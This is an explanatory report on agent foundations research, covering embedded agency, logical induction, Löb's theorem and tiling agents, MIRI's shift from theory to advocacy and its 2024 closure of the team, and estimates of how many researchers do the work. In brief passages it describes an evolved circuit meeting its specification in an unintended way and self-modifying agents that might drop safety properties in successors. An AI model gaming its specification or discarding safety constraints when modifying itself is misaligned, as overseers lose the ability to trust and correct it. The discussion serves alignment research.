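# Why agent foundations research shrank despite repeated calls for more theory

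## What agent foundations research is and where it was done

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what it means for an agent to have goals and beliefs, make choices, change itself, and trust another agent. People who work on it hope to reason about very capable AI systems before anyone builds them. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. For most of its history, its centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which ended its agent foundations team in June 2024. While the field was losing people, well-known alignment researchers kept urging newcomers to work on problems of this sort, but few did. This was partly because of money and careers, and partly because the work is unlike most of what is now called AI safety.

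### A narrow sense and a broad one

In the narrow sense, "agent foundations" means the research programme that MIRI began in 2013 and that Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). MIRI chose the name later to distinguish this agenda from a machine learning agenda it was about to pursue in parallel, according to a July 2016 note on its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would divide its time about equally between the two.

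In the broad sense, agent foundations covers any attempt at a basic theory of agency, regardless of who makes it or what mathematics they use. When the research organisation Resolution took on an agent foundations team in 2026, Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* described the aim as "new theory for understanding minds", which would fit much work that MIRI never did. Whether the field is still active depends on which sense is meant, because MIRI's programme can stop while others keep looking for a theory of agency.

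Both belong to theoretical alignment research, whose main product is definitions, proofs and arguments. This field also includes work that does not study what an agent is, such as a proof about how a weak judge could supervise a stronger system. The main product of empirical alignment research is experiments on existing AI models, which can produce results quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, describes five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that work in parallel on one known fault in a model's behaviour. Each agent proposes a remedy, trains the faulty model within a fixed budget and passes it to a separate evaluator, which scores it on data the agent has not seen. The scores appear on a shared leaderboard. A run lasts at most 48 hours and ends with a best method and its score.

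Agent foundations has no leaderboard, and Soares and Fallenstein explained why good test scores would not satisfy them anyway. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, which met the specification in a way nobody had in mind. A similar surprise could be catastrophic with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal account of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. Work on defining the problem can start before the system exists, though explaining why the system should solve it cannot.

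Agent foundations researchers use computer chess as a model for this work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the whole tree, but from the description programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Alignment researchers call a problem conceptual when the right question or definition is still missing, so that neither proof nor experiment can settle it. Machine chess was a conceptual problem before Shannon, and agent foundations consists largely of such problems.

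### The questions

The usual overview of the field is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a sequence of posts first released in 2018 and substantially revised in August 2020. It starts by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei is outside his game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. Any real AI system is in Emmy's position. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material, and can alter itself.

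"Embedded Agency" sorts the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about under four headings. Decision theory covers how the agent can compare its options when its own choice is part of that world. Embedded world-models is the problem of forming a useful picture of a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. Robust delegation is the problem of creating a successor that is more intelligent than the agent but still serves the agent's goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the agent's parts from pursuing goals of their own.

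One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples suggests that common sense would not resolve these puzzles. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, wants only money, and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it is in fact going to take the five, then "I take the ten" is false. In logic a false statement implies anything, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent built in a natural-looking way, given enough time to search, will find a proof of that useless conditional and take the five because of it.

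### Some results

The programme's most substantial theorem-proving effort concerns uncertainty about logic. Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin has landed, but assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner cannot be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although any real one is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50 per cent. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time can earn unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum.

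Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and derive many good properties from the criterion. The reasoner comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if those digits are hard to predict. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm wastes resources and that their account is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

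Another result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein report that Bárász and colleagues found programs that cooperate in a single round, without being exploitable, by reading each other's source code and acting on what they can prove about each other.

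A smaller result, from Jessica Taylor, concerns agents that pursue an imperfect measure of what people want. Suppose someone can specify a distribution of trusted actions for which the measure errs by at most c on average. An agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of those actions will then overestimate the value of its choice by at most c/f in expectation. Lowering f improves the expected score but raises this bound, which is 100c when f is 1 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant like the idea but list two gaps. Nobody knows where the trusted distribution should come from, and an agent that follows this rule has no particular reason to keep it when it rewrites itself or builds another agent. The field has spent much of its time on successors because a safety rule is of little use if the next version drops it.

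### Löb's theorem and the successor

Suppose an agent, the parent, wants to build a better version of itself, the successor. Both take only actions they can prove to be safe, and both use the same formal system, T, which is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and for statements about its own proofs.

1. The parent cannot go through the successor's future actions one by one. If it could predict them all, the successor would not be any smarter. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor does will be safe.

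2. By design, the successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. To get from there to the guarantee, the parent must itself prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". Write P for "this action is safe" and □P for "T proves P". The parent needs a proof of □P → P.

3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T can prove □P → P only where it can prove P outright. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P.

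4. So a parent that proves the guarantee for every action has a proof that every action is safe, the disastrous ones included. If T can also prove of some disastrous action that it is unsafe, T contradicts itself, and a system that contradicts itself proves everything.

5. A consistent parent that can recognise a disaster as a disaster is therefore unable to certify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could certify one that uses a weaker system, but that successor would have to build a weaker one again, and after finitely many generations there would be no trust left to hand down.

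Löb's theorem looks wrong at first, but its proof is short. Take a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and together these give a proof of P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now assume T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself. Since T proves L, it also proves P. The argument works for any P. When P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

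Researchers call the missing piece a tiling result, after the way one pattern repeats across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. It defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A tiling theorem would give conditions, known in advance, under which a safety property survives every round of self-modification. The successor may think in quite new ways as long as it keeps that property. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) asks more broadly, "when can one intelligence trust another?", which includes people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

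The insistence on proof has a practical motive. When announcing his paper with Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that each self-modification should not add an independent chance of catastrophe. If each change carried a one-in-a-thousand risk, for example, a system would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand changes unharmed. The risk does not accumulate in this way if each change is proved safe from true axioms.

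### What the example shows about the work

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff developed their paper through MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They found ways round the obstacle, but all were awkward. In one, each system trusts the next but also believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Late in 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposed letting the successor think but not act. He conceded that the problem becomes much harder once the successor may act. MIRI published a further report on the subject, by Fallenstein and Soares, in January 2015. The logical inductors of 2016 trust their own later beliefs, but they do not make decisions. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results still applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop at "good enough". They also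 described the opposite problem, in which agents that trust their future selves without any reason may put a task off for ever, since they can always do it later.

The first sketches of a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility, the standard model of rational choice, appeared in *Understanding Trust* in March 2025. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but nobody built a positive result on this for about twelve years. The simplest theorem in the paper covers an agent that fixes its whole policy in a single calculation, so the agent has no later self to trust. A second theorem, for an agent that decides case by case, needs an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace with a better one. They add that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they give practical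 advice. It is hard to know how much of this slowness is due to the problem and how much to the small number of people working on it, but a researcher who starts on such a question can expect to wait years for an answer.

Few people can tell whether the answer is any good, either. The 2013 paper was about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians, and Yudkowsky posted it as an unreviewed draft that might contain errors. *Logical Induction* has nearly fifty pages of appendices, most of them proofs. A competent logician could check these line by line and still be unsure whether the formal statement has anything to do with trust between real AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the obstacles carry over from pure logic into early systems that combine logic with probability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the standard logics of knowledge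 and belief used in game theory and computer science, and offers weaker logics that avoid it. Armstrong's remark seems to conflict with Soares and Fallenstein's claim, but a funder without specialist training could not judge whether it really does or only concerns a different kind of probabilistic reasoner.

An experiment on a current model would not help much either. Today's language models do not decide what to do by searching for proofs in one fixed formal system, and if a model left its safeguards alone in a test, that would mainly be evidence about that model and that test. Demski argues more generally that intelligent agents can undo patterns that otherwise hold reliably, so observations of them generalise badly (*Abram Demski*, the MATS training programme's page on the research he supervises).

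This leaves much open to dispute, as the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement had already shown. One critic asked why this model of self-improvement should be closer to the truth than any other, and suggested that there might be ten billion equally likely models, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. Yudkowsky answered that a first formalisation is useful because it lets people state exactly what it fails to do. The critic's point about relevance is fair, and Yudkowsky did not really answer it. He defended a way of starting when nobody knows what the final systems will look like. Neither of them appealed to data, and it is hard to think of any that would have changed the other's mind.

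### Where the work was done around 2020

MIRI was the main center for agent foundations research around 2020, though it kept part of its research private. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the institute, was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot capture the whole world. Armstrong worked on value learning and related problems at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied mathematical models of machines that are uncertain about what people want, but did more research in machine learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, was interested in decision theory and in bargaining between AI systems. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University had a longer history of studying idealised agents that stand outside the world, which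 Demski and Garrabrant contrasted with agents that are part of their world. Independent researchers, including John Wentworth, lived on grants or savings and published mostly on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

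## How MIRI's agent foundations team came to an end

MIRI took up agent foundations in 2013 and cut back its public outreach to make room for it. Over the following years, its leaders tried a more engineering-heavy kind of research, kept most of their results private, decided that the new research had largely failed, and lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In 2024, MIRI dropped agent foundations and made public outreach and policy its main work. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from MIRI's own announcements, in which the leaders explain their reasoning but say little about the team itself.

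### Mathematics instead of outreach

MIRI used to do research, teach rational thinking, and run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By 2013 it had handed the teaching to a separate organisation and the conference to Singularity University. MIRI (2013) said that April that, after three months of planning with more than twenty outside advisers, it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for an AI that improves itself in a stable way and has humane values. MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had also begun doing outreach, and MIRI could not match their universities' prestige.

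MIRI chose to begin with problems that were already mathematical, partly because this would help with recruitment. It divided the open problems into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state precisely, and mathematics problems, such as the Löbian obstacle that keeps an agent from trusting its successor. It hoped to turn the philosophy into mathematics over time, as Shannon had done for information. Any mathematician with the right background could understand a mathematics problem quickly, and might enjoy it without caring about AI risk. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on the institute's blog. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each, and MIRI wanted to learn from several of them before it hired many people.

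A year later, MIRI went further in the same direction. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it left most outreach to others, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and promised to invest more in its technical agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out that year.

### Engineers and closed doors

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described the new directions at length in *2018 Update*. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Their most ambitious aim was an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's neural networks, which adjusts the numbers inside a network step by step to reduce its errors. The alternative had to be as widely usable as gradient descent and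 produce systems whose workings people could follow and direct, but it did not have to be faster or cheaper.

Soares saw this as a new way to pursue the old goal, which he called deconfusion. It means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that he could not think coherently about eight plus infinity at age ten but could at twenty, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He believed that even experts were still as confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a task as he had been about infinity at ten.

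Soares, MIRI's director, also expected the new directions to be easier to staff. He wrote that MIRI had only known how to use a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician for the earlier work, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new projects. MIRI had chosen mathematics five years earlier partly for its appeal to outsiders, but Soares wrote that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI staff said they were excited about logical induction.

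In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He was partly worried that insights about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it very hard to predict which ones would. He thought it would be safe to share insights like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up calculations. Other insights might turn out to be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but helped researchers invent the methods that can. MIRI's researchers had noticed that this worry made them hold back even in their own thinking, and they reported thinking more freely in private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares did not expect them to get much from half-formed ideas, just as most physicists could skip Faraday's notebooks and wait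 for Maxwell's equations.

Soares expected the drawbacks "to be substantial". MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would get less outside criticism, and donors would have less information for deciding whether the work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would lose results they could have built on, though this did not worry him much. He planned to offset only some of these drawbacks, chiefly those in recruitment.

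The policy affected more than the engineering projects. Soares wrote that while working on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper about it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into papers. Mathematicians outside MIRI who were thinking of working on the problem could therefore learn that a version of it had been solved but not how, which was a poor way to draw them into the field, even if it was a sensible precaution.

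### What failed in 2020

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was slow progress. He argued that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so if a project moved slowly enough, they would do better to abandon it and try something with a real chance of success. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the research and looking for "new angles of attack".

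The project that failed was the attempt to replace gradient descent, so its failure was not a judgment on agent foundations, which had continued alongside it. The two projects MIRI chose as its most interesting public work of 2020 were both theoretical. They were infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy had developed with Alex Appel, and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Mathematical models of agents usually assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, across which the agent observes and acts. Garrabrant's framework instead allows a situation to be divided into agent and environment in different ways, and describes how those divisions are related. Demski thought that several of his own posts from that year reflected an important shift of perspective in agent foundations.

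MIRI warned readers that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, and that most of its other programmes were also private by default. An outsider could therefore see a theoretical programme producing new ideas, and leaders who were visibly discouraged about something they would not describe in detail. Outsiders could easily have concluded that MIRI had already given up on theory, though it did not do so for another four years.

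### Three years without a plan

MIRI then spent a long time looking for something better and did not find it. In late 2020 Soares and his colleagues had considered making the institute a home for many different approaches, or committing to a new one if they could find one they believed in. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and had spent 2021 and 2022 re-evaluating its strategy. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022. Soares later said that morale had been low in these years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths.

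In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee gave a personal judgement of the period. The agent foundations team looked to this person like "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, but that it resulted in essentially nothing. An employee is not a neutral judge, and the claim about the team's influence is generous, but the account suggests that the team MIRI later let go had a better record than the research push.

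Public opinion offered MIRI a way out of the impasse. In early 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* magazine calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development, and he followed it with a TED talk. Later that year, a MIRI employee wrote that the general public was "far more receptive" to arguments about extinction than the institute had expected. MIRI had wrongly assumed that the public would dismiss these arguments because people in technology tended to.

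Malo Bourgon, who had long run the institute's daily business, formally replaced Soares as its head in June 2023. When MIRI (2023) announced the change in October, it added that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research looked promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it, in addition to what MIRI funded as a whole. A research programme funded this way depends heavily on whether one of a few people believes in it. One reader of the announcement was disappointed that MIRI lacked technical momentum and hoped that other organisations would make up for it.

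MIRI published its new strategy on 5 January 2024. Harlan Stewart of its communications team summarized it that April, when the MIRI newsletter resumed. MIRI now gave priority to broad public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

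Stewart also wrote that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. It was hiring researchers, but for a new technical AI governance team, which would work on the technical side of regulation. MIRI hoped to expand that team from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year. Stewart gave no sign that the agent foundations team would end less than three months later. MIRI was probably already considering the team's future, since Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

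### The announcement of June 2024

On 14 June, MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and sponsored the team. As AI capabilities advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had turned to other priorities.

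Leadership had considered keeping the team, either by giving the researchers a new focus or by making them an independent group under fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a group that has no legal entity of its own. MIRI compared this option to its arrangement with AI Impacts, which studies the future course of AI. The money would have been restricted to the team's work. MIRI did not explain why it rejected these options, beyond saying that parting ways "made the most sense". It praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces.

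MIRI's leaders chose not to keep the researchers, but a shortage of money does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years under its growth plans. A sponsored group with its own restricted funds would not have needed to draw on that reserve, though it would have taken some administrative time and kept the team's name tied to MIRI's.

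Their reasoning resembles what Soares had written about the engineering projects in 2020. In both cases the leaders decided that the work was too slow for the time they thought was left. But in 2020 Soares wanted to free people for alignment research with better odds. By the end of 2024 MIRI held that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at the institute and in the wider field, and it wanted an international suspension of work on the most advanced AI. It had given up on both theory and experiments on existing models as ways of averting disaster in the time available, so the closure is not evidence that MIRI had come to prefer empirical work to theory.

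### What is a pause for?

Readers soon raised an objection on LessWrong, where MIRI also posted the newsletter. One understood why agent foundations no longer suited an organisation that campaigned for a pause in AI development, but argued that a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something in particular. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for people trying to solve these problems, if it thought somebody had to solve them for the future to go well. Some supporters of a pause hope it will last until there is a generation of people with genetically enhanced intelligence, who could then solve alignment themselves. The reader pointed out that even those people would want as much earlier work as possible to start from. The reader also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues would earn a living.

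Another critic argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers produce insights about alignment. By this measure, a year's delay is worth nothing if nobody does useful research during it. The formula is rough, because research also happens in whatever time would remain without a delay. But it shows why MIRI could not settle the matter just by saying that a pause was more urgent, since succeeding in buying time would make slow research more valuable.

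A member of MIRI's staff answered the original question, saying that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that they expected it to sponsor more directions in future. Its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, though the staff member thought it good that the research existed. The staff member added that MIRI was open to both alignment work and other projects, whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one, if it found something promising that suited it. Someone asked what alignment work might qualify, and whether MIRI's bar was one everyone should apply or an especially high one. Nobody from MIRI replied to those questions in the thread.

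The staff member's answer is coherent, but its reason differs slightly from the newsletter's. If agent foundations results would come too late, a long enough pause would solve the problem, and MIRI was now working for a long pause. Having too little hope in this particular programme is a different objection, which could hold even if researchers had fifty years. The two can be reconciled, since the leaders may have thought a pause too unlikely to add much to the value of slow work, or may have thought theorists could start again once governments had agreed to one. Starting again would be risky to rely on, because researchers who have moved to other jobs are hard to bring back together.

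Several readers thought the split might help both sides. One had drafted an open letter opposing it, arguing that the research might be critical and that people should have it ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up, but decided not to publish after talking to the team. This reader thought a separate organization would let the researchers raise money, choose their agenda and control their budget, "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". Another reader expected MIRI to campaign more boldly on its own and thought the theorists might win over funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

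The view is reasonable, but the separate home did not exist in June 2024. The unpublished letter's writer had spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship elsewhere and thought it would probably work for most of the individuals. The team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. An umbrella organisation for individual researchers seemed the most likely short-term answer, and another reader thought it a better starting point than pushing everyone towards one programme. Much of the former team did not share an employer again until 2026.

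One reader also asked for a post-mortem on MIRI's agent foundations work, and another wanted one on the 2013 decision to turn to technical research. Another reader wondered what would have happened if MIRI had kept the Singularity Summit, which might have given it a great deal of influence by the time it returned to advocacy. A proper post-mortem could have helped people decide whether to enter the field by showing whether the leaders had found something wrong with the programme or had only run out of time for it. The newsletter's few sentences did not make this clear.

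### Demski's account

Demski gave his account on 8 August 2024 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. After the months of discussion inside MIRI, he had spent further months applying for grants and looking for work, but he had not secured any funding. He wrote that, for his own sanity, he would mostly stop worrying about funding and return to research.

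He had set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pay a regular sum. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he would rather have many people pay because they thought his work important than keep justifying it in grant applications. The highest level of support was at first $50 a month. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of people at that level to earn a salary, which was a lot to ask of so small a community. (200 supporters would bring in $120,000 a year.) Other commenters on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* urged him to ask for much more. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it.

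Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he would do better to continue roughly as before than to switch to something else. This fits the staff member's remark that the research was worth having even if MIRI would not support it. Demski planned to keep working on the tiling problem and on clarifying basic concepts such as human values, and he remained interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research. He also planned to work more openly, because he had come to think that secrecy slowed research down. He would post more of his results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, perhaps write academic papers, and hold some of his research calls in public, though he noted that a future employer might want him to work differently.

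## How many people did the work, and how the number changed

According to the best available figures, agent foundations gained people and organisations between 2020 and 2023, but its share of technical AI safety research fell by more than half. Whether the field shrank therefore depends on whether one measures the number of people doing the work, their share of a growing field, or the number of organisations employing them. The closure of MIRI's team does not by itself show how many people stopped doing agent foundations.

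### McAleese's count

Those figures come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese listed the technical AI safety organisations he could find and recorded when each one began, when it closed if it had, one research category and one staff estimate. He estimated staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. For each estimate he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". His total for each year is the sum of the estimates for the organisations active that year.

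McAleese counted 604 FTEs in 67 active organisations. His first total was 620 FTEs in 68 organisations, but a reader noticed that he had entered Apart Research twice. The curve he fitted to the staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21 per cent a year, but growth since 2020, when his entries add up to 154 FTEs, has been about 31 per cent a year. The largest categories in 2025 were the safety of language models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and a mixed group of mostly other empirical work.

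He listed four organisations under agent foundations. MIRI has 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs) until it closes as a research organisation in 2024. CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, has 2 from 2017, and Dovetail Research, led by Alex Altair, has 5 from 2022. Orthogonal, which worked on giving an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics, has 1 from 2023. The totals for three of the years are as follows.

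| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations FTEs | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| All technical AI safety FTEs | 154 | 522 | 604 |
| Agent foundations share | 7.8% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Agent foundations organisations | 2 | 4 | 3 |

From 2020 to 2025 the headcount fell by a third and the share by about five-sixths. Most of the fall in share happened because other kinds of research grew. If agent foundations had kept its 12 FTEs, its share would still have dropped to 2 per cent, and it would have needed about 50 FTEs in 2025 to keep the share it had in 2020. After 2023 the main cause was different. With its 18 FTEs intact, the field would have slipped only from 3.4 to 2.9 per cent. The rest of the drop is MIRI's ten people leaving the table. (MIRI itself reappears in McAleese's list of non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs that began in 2024.)

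The number of theoretical alignment researchers may have grown overall, even though fewer of them studied what agents are. The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, has 4 FTEs from 2021. Including it raises the 2023 figure to 22 FTEs (4.2 per cent) and the 2025 figure to 12 (2 per cent). Vincent Conitzer's group, which works on game theory for AI systems, adds another 8 from 2022. With both groups, the 2025 figure is 20 FTEs, up from 12 in 2020, though the share still fell to 3.3 per cent.

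### What the count leaves out

McAleese's model used the same staff figure for an organisation in every year of its existence, so it counted 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere in 2015. The model's figure for that year was about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

This makes the early field look too big, and agent foundations' early share too small. McAleese's 2022 version of the count assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Applying that rule to the organisations that existed in 2020, and assuming that those that later closed reached full size in their last year, gives a field of about 80 FTEs, with about 10 (12 per cent) in agent foundations. By this estimate, agent foundations' share fell even more steeply, but its headcount fell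 only from about 10 to 8.

McAleese's table lists a constant 10 FTEs at MIRI until 2024, so it also omits MIRI's cutbacks after 2020. Some of the loss that appears as a sudden drop in 2024 probably happened years earlier. Some of the people counted may not have worked on agent foundations, since MIRI also had engineers and other technical projects.

A bigger problem for this field is that McAleese counted organisations. He gave a few individual researchers their own rows, such as Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, but not John Wentworth, Abram Demski or Scott Garrabrant. When an organisation closes, its people therefore disappear from the count even if they continue the same work. The 2025 figure would be 18 FTEs, the same as in 2023, if all ten people from MIRI had continued full time, and 8 if they had all stopped. Neither is likely. Demski, for example, continued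 his research but had trouble finding money for it.

The count leaves out many people in other kinds of safety research too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated it had about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had counted 10. A commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years had risen considerably between his two versions, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed his assumption about their growth. These changes explain much of the revision but do not rule out an undercount.

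These omissions affect the share in opposite directions. If the whole field were twice as large and agent foundations still had 8 FTEs, its share would be 0.7 per cent. But counting a few missing independent researchers would raise the share, because they would increase the 8 by a large proportion and barely change the field's total of 604. The data support a share anywhere from under 1 to about 3 per cent in 2025, so 1.3 per cent is a rough estimate.

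McAleese also put each organisation in a single category, and some could easily have gone elsewhere. He put the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong's former employer, under miscellaneous research, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI under the safety of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He listed the Center on Long-Term Risk as non-technical, with 5 FTEs, despite its interest in decision theory. A broader definition of agent foundations would include some of these people, but it would also raise the 2020 figure, because all three organisations existed by then. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, so counting its theorists would add to the later losses.

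### What the yearly reviews add

Another way to count researchers is by line of research, which includes people who don't belong to an organisation. Gavin Leech did this in 2023 in the first of a yearly series of "shallow reviews". The reviews list active research agendas, with a few names, recent results and, where possible, a staff estimate for each agenda. The series continued with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

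The estimates for the agendas closest to agent foundations are rough. A question mark in the table is the reviewers' own.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's theory of learning agents | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Orthogonal's mathematical goals | 3? | 1–10 | no entry |
| Altair's work | ? | 2 | no separate figure |
| Tiling agents | no entry | no entry | 1–10 |

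Wentworth mainly studies natural abstractions, the question of whether different minds, human or artificial, tend to learn the same concepts because of how the world is structured. The 2025 general entry for agent foundations, which covers Altair and his colleagues, has no staff estimate.

These figures don't show a collapse outside MIRI, but they can't rule out quite a large change either. A group could shrink from eight people to two, or grow from two to eight, and still be listed as "1–10". Only Kosoy's agenda has a firm figure in all three years, and it gained one person. The reviewers had little time to find better numbers, since they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025.

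The reviews are even less useful for tracking MIRI's own team. Leech left out secret research, and his theory section has no entry for the team, although he lists MIRI among Kosoy's funders. The 2024 reviewers considered MIRI a policy organisation and outside their scope. Because the reviews never included the team, they don't show the largest single loss in McAleese's data.

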